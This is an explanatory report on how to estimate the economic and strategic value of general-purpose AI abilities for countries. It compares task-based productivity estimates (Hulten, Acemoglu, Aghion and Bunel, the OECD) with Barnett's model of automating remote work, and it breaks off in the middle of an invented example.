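# The economic value of general-purpose AI abilities by domain, and what it means for national competitiveness

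## What it means for an AI ability to be worth something to a country

General-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of work without having been built for any one of them. Governments and investors want to know what these abilities are worth, but estimates vary widely. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* lists some forecasts in which AI makes an economy about 1 per cent larger and others in which it adds 45 per cent, mostly over ten years.

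People also disagree about where the value lies. Manyika and Hassabis (2026), two senior figures at Google, wrote that public attention to chatbots and productivity tools has left the benefits for science underappreciated. The research group Epoch AI argues nearly the opposite in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Others see the most value in robots, because so much work is physical, or in military uses, where a small advantage can matter more than a large income. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because people measure different things and call them all value.

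By late 2026 general-purpose models do useful work in each of these domains. In offices they write and test software, draft documents and carry out long, multi-step computer tasks. In research, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) in February that models had become useful assistants at a high level, and in mathematics they now prove new results themselves. Robots running on these models can follow spoken instructions and handle unfamiliar objects, though less dependably than the models handle text. Military staffs can use the models to sort reports and draft plans. In cyber operations the models find and exploit software flaws. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, when the developer Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, it was worried about cyberattacks and gave a group of organisations a preview so that they could improve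 their defences.

### Value to the world, to one country, and over other countries

*Value to the world* is everything people anywhere gain from an ability, minus the cost of providing it. *Value captured by a country* is the part of that gain the country keeps as income, in profits, wages and taxes. *Strategic value* is what the ability adds to a state's power over other states, whether or not it raises anybody's income.

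An innovation can be worth far more than the profit its innovator makes from it. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, counting only profit above a normal return on their investment. Buyers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices. The estimate depends on how fast rivals erode an innovator's profit, which Nordhaus had to assume, but it stayed between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent under his alternative assumptions. A country may keep a larger share of the gains than its innovating firms do, because many of the buyers may live there too.

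Strategic value is different again because it is relative. If every state becomes a tenth richer, all are better off, but none has gained on the others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to assessing competitiveness from the US Congress's audit office, gives the example of talent, where a country that attracts foreign researchers gains directly at the expense of the countries they leave. A state can also have leverage without much income from AI. The Council on Foreign Relations expects some countries to miss the broad economic gains but still have influence because they dominate one key input. Such an input is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny it to others.

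GAO calls a country competitive in AI if it performs as well as or better than others toward a specified outcome, which may be economic, societal or strategic. Without a specified outcome, a claim that one country is ahead has no definite meaning. GAO also separates development (making AI systems) from deployment (putting them to practical use), and a country can do well at one while lagging at the other.

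### One drug on every measure

An invented example illustrates the differences. A firm in country A pays an AI developer in the same country $20 million to use a general-purpose model and finds a new heart drug with it. Ten million people worldwide take the drug each year, one million of them in A. A year's supply sells for $200. A contractor in country B makes all the pills and charges $50 per patient per year, which just covers its costs. Each year, each patient avoids $500 of hospital care and gains about one extra week of healthy life, worth about $2,000 if a year of life is worth $100,000. Country A has 20 million workers.

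| Measure | Result in the example |
| --- | --- |
| AI developer's revenue | $20 million, once |
| Drug firm's revenue | $2 billion a year |
| Hospital costs saved worldwide | $5 billion a year, or $3 billion after paying for the drug |
| Addition to A's GDP | $150 million to $1.5 billion a year, depending on the bookkeeping |
| Addition to A's output per worker | $7.50 to $75 a year |
| Value to the world | $24.5 billion a year |

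**Seller revenue** is the easiest number to find because it is in company accounts. It leaves out what buyers gain beyond the price they pay. In this example, the AI developer's fee is less than a thousandth of the drug's worth to the world in a single year. Revenue can also overstate value. If the new drug replaced an equally good one, the firm would still receive $2 billion, but most of that would be a transfer from a rival.

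**Cost savings** are a suitable measure when AI does an existing job more cheaply. They leave out anything new, which here is the extra week of life, by far the largest item. They also overstate the country's gain if freed resources, such as nurses and hospital beds, stand idle, even though the health service has saved money.

**GDP**, gross domestic product, is the market value of what a country produces in a year. The firm in A adds $150 of value per patient, so A's GDP should rise by $1.5 billion. Whether it does depends on how statisticians treat pills that ship from B to patients abroad without entering A. The United States does not record such sales as exports. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) shows the effect for computer chips. Suppose Nvidia, which designs its chips in America, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make one and sells it to a foreign server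 maker for $40,000, and an American data centre then buys it inside a server for $50,000. The statistics add $50,000 of domestic spending, subtract $50,000 of imports, and omit the $30,000 that Nvidia contributed. Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. If A's statisticians used the same method, its measured GDP would rise by only $150 million, the markup on its own million patients.

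Denmark's statistics have a category for such activity, which Danmarks Nationalbank's *Increased pharmaceutical exports have both aggregate and distributional effects* describes as "merchanting and processing." It covers goods that Danish firms buy abroad, or make there from inputs, and then sell abroad. Drug companies have been a main driver of its recent growth.

GDP can also overstate how much a country gains. The American company Eli Lilly makes the ingredients of two weight-loss drugs in Ireland, and its exports account for a significant part of the GDP growth reported in The Irish Times' *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year* (2026). CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025*, from Ireland's statistics office, later lowered that early estimate to 8.0 per cent. It also found that modified gross national income, a measure meant to strip out the distortions that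 multinationals cause, grew by 4.7 per cent. An income measure like this is the better one to check first when asking what a country keeps.

Spending on AI is also easily confused with gains from using it. A data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. The White House calculates that AI investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest of the forecasts it lists. That inference is weak because those forecasts concern what the use of AI will add after a decade.

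**Productivity** is measured in two main ways. *Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth is the part of output growth that more workers or machines do not explain. The drug raises both in country A, because finding it took few people and little equipment. If an office instead buys every clerk an expensive machine, output per clerk may jump while TFP hardly changes. Epoch AI cites official US figures showing that labour productivity grew by around 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022 and TFP by 0.8 per cent, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for the other. Both measures take output from the national accounts, so they miss what GDP misses, and both are slow to reflect new technology. According to the White House, many of the productivity gains of the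 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

**Welfare that GDP omits** is the largest part of the drug's value. Its main component is *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and what the buyer does pay. Patients and their health services gain $2,300 per patient after paying for the drug, or $23 billion altogether, and the firm gets $1.5 billion, about 6 per cent of the total. The split was similar for real HIV drugs. In *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, Philipson and Jena (2005) compared the survival of Americans infected with HIV before and after the new drugs arrived, put a money value on the added years, and extended the calculation to future patients. They estimated about $1.33 trillion of surplus for patients and $63 billion of profit for the makers, or 5 per cent, before research costs. All such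 results depend heavily on the money value placed on a year of life. At $50,000 instead of $100,000, the hypothetical drug is worth $14.5 billion a year to the world.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked representative samples of American adults who use AI tools whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would want $98 to do so in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, the estimated annual value rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

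In March the median user said they would accept about $11 to give up the tools, so a minority who value them very highly account for most of the total surplus. Respondents also did not have to act on their answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion, but that figure covers only consumer spending in 2025, and the industry's leading firms have been tripling their sales each year. Nearly half of the respondents also used the tools for work, so adding the surplus to a separate estimate of productivity gains would probably count some of the same benefit twice.

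The drug gives A very little power over other states, since everyone can buy it at $200 and A's extra income is small relative to its economy. If any country gains leverage, it may be B, which earns almost nothing from the pills but could stop making them. That leverage would last only until another country opened a plant.

### From an ability to a gain

Knowing that a model can do a task is only the first step in estimating what that ability is worth to a country. *Exposure* is the share of tasks in a job, sector or country that AI could speed up or take over. Researchers broadly agree on which occupations are exposed but disagree on how much, according to Yale Budget Lab work cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. *Adoption* is the share of firms or workers who use AI in their main work, and *diffusion* is the spread of a technology across firms, sectors and countries over time. Surveys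 of adoption can mislead if they count any use of AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, 71 per cent reported some use of AI but only 7 per cent reported significant use.

A *spillover* is a benefit that goes to people or firms other than those who paid for it. Rival laboratories that read about the heart drug and find a better one receive a spillover, and so do employers whose staff take fewer sick days because of the drug. Spillovers raise an innovation's total value to the world and often lower the innovator's share of it.

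The last two terms explain much of the gap between modest and enormous forecasts. A *bottleneck* is a task or input that limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose that finding a candidate drug takes one year and testing it on patients takes eight. An AI system that finds candidates instantly would shorten the process from nine years to eight, or by 11 per cent. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, so adding more of the plentiful one raises output less and less. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If computer simulation could replace most of the testing on patients, the elasticity would be higher and the same AI system would be worth far more.

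### The order of an estimate

GAO tells analysts to select the outcome they care about before they collect any indicators. An estimate of what an AI ability is worth should start in the same place, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones:

1. Decide whether the question is about value to the world, value captured by a country or strategic value, and fix the country and the date.
2. Choose the measure that fits, and state whether it is a yearly flow, a one-off sum, a rate of growth or a level reached by some date. An economy that ends up 7 per cent larger after ten years has grown by only about 0.7 percentage points more each year.
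3. For each domain, estimate exposure, then the saving or improvement on each exposed task, then adoption by the chosen date.
4. Reduce the result for bottlenecks and for the cost of running the AI, and add spillovers where there is evidence for them.
5. Put the domains on the same measure before comparing them, and remove anything counted twice.
6. Trace who receives the income, including foreign owners, suppliers and customers.
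7. Judge strategic value separately, by asking what the ability lets one state do to another, how soon rivals could match it, and who controls the inputs it needs.

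## Estimating gains from tasks, exposure and adoption

Most published estimates of what AI will add to an economy come from multiplying three numbers: the share of work that AI could speed up, the share of that work on which people will actually use it, and the average saving when they do. Economists have used different values for these numbers and reached answers that differ by a factor of ten, so it is useful to check which number is responsible for a given estimate.

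### Hulten's theorem

The calculation rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a year and spends $10 billion of that on processing invoices. Software then cuts the cost of processing an invoice by 20 per cent. Firms need $2 billion less labour and equipment to process the same number of invoices, and those workers and machines can make $2 billion of something else. Total output rises by 2 per cent, which is the task's share of costs (10 per cent) times the saving on it (20 per cent).

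Hulten showed that this holds for small changes in any efficient economy, however firms combine their tasks. In a competitive market, each worker and machine earns about what it adds to output, so the freed resources are worth roughly the same wherever they go next. The analyst therefore does not need to know how easily one task can replace another. The result depends on the freed workers finding other work and prices staying reasonably close to costs.

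For AI, economists usually split the two factors into four. *AI Economics* (2026) gives a version much like this one:

> TFP gain ≈ exposed share of tasks × share of those on which AI pays × labour saving per task × labour's share of costs

The last factor is needed because most experiments measure working time rather than total cost. If AI saves a quarter of the time a task takes, and wages are half of the task's cost, the cost falls by only an eighth.

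### The OECD's version

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, apply the method to one sector at a time. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, use three factors:

> sector's productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × change in adoption

They set the gain per task at 30 per cent, based on experiments with workers. For exposure, they use Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of the tasks in O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation. A task counts as exposed if AI can make it at least 50 per cent faster. The change in adoption is the rise over ten years in the share of firms that use AI intensively in their core work. Nobody knows that number yet, so they estimate it from the spread of earlier technologies. Ten years after becoming easy to use, electricity had reached 23 per cent of American firms, computers and the internet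 about 40 per cent, and mobile phones 60 per cent of individuals.

Take a sector such as finance or IT services, where about half of the tasks are exposed, and let adoption rise by 40 percentage points:

> 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

The sector becomes 6 per cent more productive over ten years, or about 0.6 per cent a year. The same calculation works for a whole country, but an exposure of 0.5 is high at that level. On the OECD's narrower definition, exposure ranges from 20 per cent in India to 40 per cent in Luxembourg. Only a wider definition, which includes extra software built around the models, gives figures of 50 per cent or more. Multiplying the productivity gain by GDP gives its value in money. The blog Conversable Economist puts US GDP at about $32 trillion in 2026, so a 6 per cent gain would be worth about $1.9 trillion a year once fully realised.

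The adoption factor in the formula is the increase in adoption, because the gains from firms that already use AI are already in the economy. If adoption rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the factor is 0.3 and the result is 4.5 per cent. The factor should also count only firms that use AI intensively. In 2024, according to the OECD, about 14 per cent of European firms used AI in some way, but only about 3 per cent used it in core operations.

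The OECD formula also has no labour share. Workers in the experiments used computers and office space as well as their own time, so Filippucci and colleagues treat the 30 per cent as a saving on all inputs together. Counting it as a saving on labour alone, with labour at 53.5 per cent of costs, would reduce the estimate in the same example by almost half, from 6 per cent to 3.2, without changing any assumption about AI.

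The result is a gain in TFP. Labour productivity should rise by more, since firms that become more productive usually also invest in more equipment. In the OECD's first estimate, *Miracle or Myth*, a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year corresponds to a labour productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points.

### Acemoglu against Aghion and Bunel

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who circulated it in 2024 and published it the next year. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of Hulten's theorem to existing studies of exposure and task savings. His four inputs are:

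- **Exposed tasks: 19.9 per cent of GDP.** This comes from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
- **Share of those on which AI pays: 23 per cent.** Svanberg and colleagues had studied computer vision, meaning software that interprets images, and found that at current costs it would be worth installing for 23 per cent of the tasks it could do.
- **Labour saving: 27 per cent.** This is the average of a writing experiment (40 per cent) and a study of customer-service staff (14 per cent).
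- **Labour's share of costs in exposed work: 53.5 per cent.**

The first two figures give 4.6 per cent of the economy's tasks, and the last two give a 14.4 per cent cost saving on each of those tasks. Multiplying these results gives a gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used Acemoglu's formula but interpreted the evidence differently, and estimated a productivity gain of 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table starts from Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of 0.66 per cent and replaces his inputs with theirs one after another. Both sets of values are from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

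| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after this change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share on which AI pays | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

Exposure triples the result and profitability more than doubles it. The experiments multiply it by only 1.5, though they get most of the attention in public arguments about AI and productivity.

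Acemoglu's exposure estimate looks safer than Aghion and Bunel's. Their 60 per cent comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires, whereas Eloundou and colleagues rated its tasks. It is also a share of tasks, not of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume the two shares are similar provided that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors, but the OECD's figures show that they are fairly concentrated. In addition, experimenters mostly tested AI on work that suited it well, so a saving of 40 per cent probably does not apply to every task in a much broader category.

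Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Using a figure of 23 per cent for the whole decade assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel use an estimate that computing costs fall by 22 per cent a year. Svanberg and colleagues themselves project that, at that rate, about half of the suitable tasks would be worth automating within ten years.

The dispute over savings is about one study, an experiment in which programmers finished a task in 56 per cent less time. Aghion and Bunel included it, and they also used a later, higher figure for the customer-service staff. They say Acemoglu left the experiment out because its task was too narrowly defined.

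Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate without the formula. Annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points if it matched the effect of the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This supports their side only weakly, because they chose two technologies already known to have raised productivity a lot.

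### The estimates of 2023

Both papers were partly a response to much larger estimates that banks and consultants published soon after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023 Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth and raise world GDP by 7 per cent. They used task descriptions for each occupation to judge which activities AI could take over. They then assumed that a small group of workers would lose their jobs and mostly find others, while a much larger group would keep their jobs and become more productive.

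For that second group, they relied on studies of firms that had adopted AI rather than experiments on single tasks, according to Filippucci and colleagues. Those studies found extra growth in workers' productivity of about 2.6 per cent a year. Firms that adopt a technology early are often already better managed, so some of that growth might have happened without AI. The ten years in the Goldman Sachs estimate start only when adoption is widespread, which people who quote the figure often omit.

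In June 2023, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that 63 business uses of generative AI would be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to companies worldwide if they put them into practice. The estimate isn't tied to a specific date. McKinsey separately estimated that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to 2040, which overlaps with the OECD's range. The McKinsey figures above 3 points that still circulate also cover all other kinds of automation.

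These forecasts are no longer the highest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, sets out three scenarios for 2030 and matches the 2023 forecasts to the middle one.

### Which sectors gain most

Filippucci and colleagues project ten-year gains ranging from about 1 per cent in manual industries such as agriculture, fishing and wood products to over 10 per cent in professional services, telecommunications, finance and IT services. The table shows the exposure of the top five sectors on the narrower definition, averaged across OECD and G20 countries, with construction for comparison. The last column uses the formula, assuming a 30 per cent gain per task and a 40-point rise in adoption.

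| Sector | Exposed tasks | Ten-year gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IT services | 52% | 6.2% |
| Finance | 48% | 5.8% |
| Publishing and media | 47% | 5.6% |
| Professional services | 45% | 5.4% |
| Telecommunications | 43% | 5.2% |
| Construction | 10–20% | 1.2–2.4% |

The top sectors have the largest estimated gains because their staff spend much of the day writing, coding and analysing, which language models can speed up. Construction gains less because most of a builder's tasks are physical. Its estimated gain varies between countries mainly because some construction industries employ more managers, professionals and clerks. Even if adoption rises by 60 percentage points, the formula gives IT services a gain of only 9.4 per cent on the narrower definition, so the double-digit results must depend on the wider one.

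This is in effect a ranking of sectors by exposure, because the OECD economists assume the same 30 per cent gain per task in every sector and the same percentage-point rise in adoption across all sectors of a country. The experiments behind the 30 per cent figure found gains ranging from about 15 per cent in customer service to 56 per cent in coding. Adoption also varies: up to 25 per cent of firms in knowledge-intensive services already use AI, against less than 5 per cent in manufacturing and other manual work. If that gap keeps widening, the sectors' gains will differ more than the projection shows.

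Estimates of the total gain must also account for shifts in spending between sectors. When IT services get cheaper, customers may buy somewhat more but spend less overall. The fast-improving sector then shrinks as a share of the economy, and total growth depends more on sectors that AI has hardly changed. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) allows for it in a model of 65 American industries and still finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth.

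Filippucci, Gal and Schief show in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* that it would backfire for a government to keep workers in the fast-improving sectors, even though the Baumol effect seems to suggest doing so. If too many workers stayed in IT, they would produce more services than customers want, so prices would have to fall even further and the economy would lose more than it gained. When workers move to hospitals or building sites, the labour saved in IT produces extra output there.

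### Where the method goes wrong

Exposure ratings are only judgements that AI could speed up a task, and they go out of date faster than the other inputs. The standard ratings describe language models as they were in 2023, and even the OECD's wider definition adds only software built on those models. Today's models carry out long, multi-step computer tasks that the raters were not asked to consider. Moving from the narrower to the wider definition raises exposure across the OECD and G20 from 20–40 per cent of tasks to 30–60 per cent, and raises the estimated gain by about half. The OECD economists considered robots in an earlier paper but left them out of the 2026 one because it is unclear how soon advances in language models will improve robots.

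Estimates of the gain per task come from trials whose results may not carry over to ordinary work. The seven studies that Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD review tested tools from 2023 or earlier, usually on one kind of task with a clear beginning and end. The largest effects were in coding, where the estimates were also imprecise. In a firm, a report written in half the time may still wait a week for approval. Many firms have tried AI, but few have got beyond pilot projects, according to research that Filippucci and colleagues cite. They expect gains to start slowly while firms reorganise and to speed up later, but their model does not include this pattern.

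The same studies can also lead to an underestimate, because some report time saved and others report extra output. If each task takes 40 per cent less time, a worker can do 67 per cent more tasks in an hour. Converting time savings to extra output raises the average effect in the seven studies from 37 to 57 per cent, or from 31 to 41 per cent without the coding studies.

The 57 per cent figure may not be the right one to put into the formula. Suppose a task makes up 10 per cent of all costs and AI cuts the time it takes by 40 per cent, which raises output per hour by 67 per cent. Multiplying the task's share by the time saved gives an aggregate gain of 4 per cent, and multiplying it by the extra output gives 6.7 per cent. The higher figure is right only if people can easily replace other tasks with the faster one, at an elasticity of substitution of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, which Korinek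 and colleagues use, the gain is about 4.7 per cent. The OECD's 30 per cent is therefore cautious, but less so than the converted average suggests.

The calculation leaves out new products and new kinds of work. In the earlier heart drug example, it would count the hours that AI saved the firm's researchers but not the drug itself. Aghion and Bunel call their estimate a lower bound because it omits AI's effect on the production of ideas. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this kind of omission its main objection, arguing that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. That is a fair criticism of how people use the 0.66 per cent figure. Changing the four inputs would not fix this, because gains from discovery need a separate estimate. Acemoglu has pointed to an omission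 in the other direction, which is that some new AI products, such as manipulative or addictive content, may add to GDP and still leave people worse off.

Hulten's theorem fails when changes are large. Suppose AI affects tasks making up 20 per cent of all costs. The table shows how much total output rises if those tasks become 10 per cent cheaper or 100 times cheaper, in a simple economy with the same elasticity between all tasks.

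| Elasticity of substitution | Tasks 10% cheaper | Tasks 100 times cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no substitution) | 2.0% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 49% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 151% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1,980% |

For the small change, the elasticity hardly matters, and the theorem's estimate of 2 per cent is close enough in every row. For the large change, it matters more than anything else. With no substitution, the other 80 per cent of costs remain and limit the gain. At an elasticity of 2, the economy shifts towards whatever has become nearly free and grows about twentyfold. Estimating what happens when AI does some class of work at almost no cost therefore requires a full model of automation rather than this method.

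### What the method still offers, and which inputs have changed

The theorem is accurate for moderate cost savings. Korinek and colleagues checked it on their middle scenario, in which AI affects 30 per cent of tasks by 2030, people use it 40 per cent of the time on those tasks, and each use cuts costs by about 36 per cent (0.45 in logarithms). With labour at 60 per cent of income, the formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent from the exact solution of their model. That error of about a tenth is small next to the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and that of Aghion and Bunel, which comes from different inputs. Critics of a result can also replace an input they think is wrong, which is much harder with a large economic model. The MIT Stone Center has put a calculator online for this purpose.

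Some outside evidence supports results in the middle of the range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, found that the median respondent in each group expects US GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 2.0 per cent in typical medium-run forecasts. Many of the specialists will have read the papers discussed here, though, so their agreement is not fully independent.

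Acemoglu's most outdated input is his estimate that AI would be profitable for 23 per cent of suitable tasks. According to Filippucci and colleagues, the cost of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80 per cent in two years, or more than half each year. In the projections that Aghion and Bunel used, a fall of 50 per cent a year makes AI profitable for about 80 per cent of suitable tasks within a decade. Replacing 23 per cent with 80 per cent in Acemoglu's calculation raises the estimated ten-year productivity gain from 0.66 to 2.3 per cent.

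Adoption has also risen faster than in the OECD's central case. The share of businesses using AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States. If adoption stays on this faster path, it will reach about 60 per cent in ten years, as mobile phone adoption did, and the gain in the worked example will rise from 6 to 9 per cent. However, business surveys overstate how much work people do with AI. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, but Korinek and colleagues assume that it is involved only 10 per cent of the time even on the tasks it affects, because firms that use it do so for only a few tasks, and not every time.

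Estimates of the gain per task differ more. Korinek and colleagues start from 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 35 to 57 per cent more output per hour, based on field trials and leading firms. An estimate from conversations with Anthropic's model Claude is 1.6, or about five times the output. People tend to bring a chatbot the tasks it does well, so this figure is better read as an upper limit than as an average for all exposed work.

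Researchers can now estimate exposure from what people do with AI instead of rating what it might do. Korinek and colleagues use records of work with Claude from late 2025, count assistance at half the weight of full automation, and put exposure at 14 per cent of the economy's tasks. Their three scenarios for 2030 raise this to 20, 30 or 50 per cent and also vary adoption and the gain per task. Measured from 2024, TFP ends up 0.7, 3.1 or 13.4 per cent higher than it would be without AI. GDP rises more, by 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent, because investors also add a great deal of capital.

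The formula can also be applied to their starting values for mid-2026. With 14 per cent of tasks affected, use on 10 per cent of occasions, a gain of 0.35 and a labour share of 0.6, it implies that AI has already raised American TFP by about 0.3 per cent, nearly half of what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade.

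## Office and software work

Many people in rich countries do much of their work with only a computer and an internet connection. Automating all such work would be too large a change for Hulten's theorem to apply, so estimating its effect requires a model of how computer work combines with other work. Matthew Barnett built one for Epoch AI in 2025 and concluded that the US economy would probably grow tenfold, and would roughly double even on pessimistic assumptions.

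### How much work is remote

Barnett counts a task as remote if a person could do it entirely from home with digital tools. He had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every task in the O*NET database, and then checked a small random sample by hand. The model labelled about 34 per cent of tasks as remote. The five most important tasks are all remote in only 13 per cent of occupations.

The 34 per cent figure weights every task equally, though some tasks are paid much more than others. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37 per cent of American jobs from home, and that those jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages. Remote work's share of income is therefore probably above 34 per cent. O*NET also omits some of what people do. In a Stanford project covering six occupations, its lists matched 79 per cent of the tasks workers described in interviews, according to Market Business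 News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*. Fuller lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others, so the gaps don't show whether 34 per cent is too high or too low.

### The production function and its results

Barnett uses a standard formula for total output:

> Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote labour and N is physical (non-remote) labour. A is the general level of technology, and α is the weight on remote labour, here 0.34. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Automation hugely increases R, because AI agents join or replace the people who do remote tasks. For simplicity, A, R, N and Y all start at 1, so later values of Y give output as a multiple of its starting level.

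At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

> Y = 1 ÷ (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

With unlimited remote labour, 0.34/R falls to zero and output reaches 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times its starting level. Physical work keeps output from rising further, however many agents the country adds. The limit rises if people who lose remote work take up physical tasks. If half of them do, physical labour grows from 66 to 83 per cent of the original workforce, or 1.26 times its starting level, and output reaches 1.26/0.66, or 1.9 times. If all of them do, output reaches 2.3 times its starting level.

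At an elasticity of 10, ρ is 0.9. With 100 times the remote labour, R^0.9 is about 63, and 0.34 × 63 + 0.66 is about 22. Raising 22 to the power 1/0.9 gives an economy 31 times its original size. For other values, the table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, with physical labour unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the remote labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
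| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 16 | 130 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 26 | 241 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31 | 303 |

Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the results far more than raising it from 2 to 10, so whether the true figure stays above 1 matters much more than whether it is 4 or 10. The weight on remote labour also matters, but less. Using the 46 per cent wage share instead of 34 per cent raises the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.5 to 1.9 times, before anyone changes jobs.

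US GDP is about $32 trillion, so growing to 1.5 times that size would add roughly $16 trillion a year. Doing so over ten years would require average growth of about 4 per cent a year. Over the same period, doubling GDP would require 7 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise would require about 26 per cent.

Barnett illustrates the two cases with farming and textiles. Farming became vastly more productive, but people wanted only so much food, and farming is now 1 or 2 per cent of US GDP. British textile making, by contrast, grew into a key part of the economy when it mechanised in the Industrial Revolution. In the formula, if the amount of remote labour grows to 100 times its current level, remote work's share of income falls from 34 per cent to under 1 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and rises to 97 per cent at an elasticity of 10.

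The elasticity therefore also affects who gains. When it is low, physical workers become scarce relative to everything else and their pay rises. Korinek and colleagues, who use an elasticity of 0.5 in their scenarios for 2030, find a mild version of this. In their middle scenario, knowledge workers' wages stay roughly flat while other workers' wages rise more, according to Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*. When the elasticity is high, most of the income goes to whoever owns the agents.

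### The evidence for a high elasticity

Barnett's main evidence comes from the pandemic. In early 2020 roughly a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have come from the millions of people who stopped working. Barnett reasons that output should have dropped much further if remote work were a poor substitute for work in person. Fitting the production function to US data since 2008 gives an elasticity of 12.9, though he warns against trusting the exact number.

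This evidence is weaker than it looks. The people who worked from home were mostly those whose tasks could already be done remotely. Nurses, lorry drivers and warehouse staff kept going to work, so the pandemic did not test whether remote work could replace what they do. The government also spent heavily to support the economy. And, as Barnett accepts, GDP may have missed a decline in quality, for example when doctors saw patients by video.

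He also considers another explanation, that far more than a third of tasks were suitable for remote work all along. He argues that the conclusion would be the same, because AI could then take over more of the economy. This argument holds for a large gain but not for a tenfold one, because at an elasticity of 0.5, remote tasks would have to make up 90 per cent of the economy for unlimited remote labour to raise output ten times.

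The other evidence is about skilled and unskilled labour, which Barnett uses as a stand-in for remote and physical work. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between 1 and 3, but the true figure may be nearer 4 because journals tend to publish the lower results. The comparison is loose because surgeons are highly skilled but work with their hands, while many call-centre staff need no degree and could work from anywhere.

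Even a perfect measurement would describe only today's average elasticity. That average combines parts of the economy where remote work substitutes easily for physical work with parts where it hardly substitutes at all, and their weights change as remote labour becomes abundant. In an invented economy, for example, 40 per cent of spending goes on things that only physical work can produce, such as building, haulage and nursing. In the other 60 per cent, the elasticity of substitution between remote and physical labour is 10. Buyers switch between the two groups of products with an elasticity of only 0.5.

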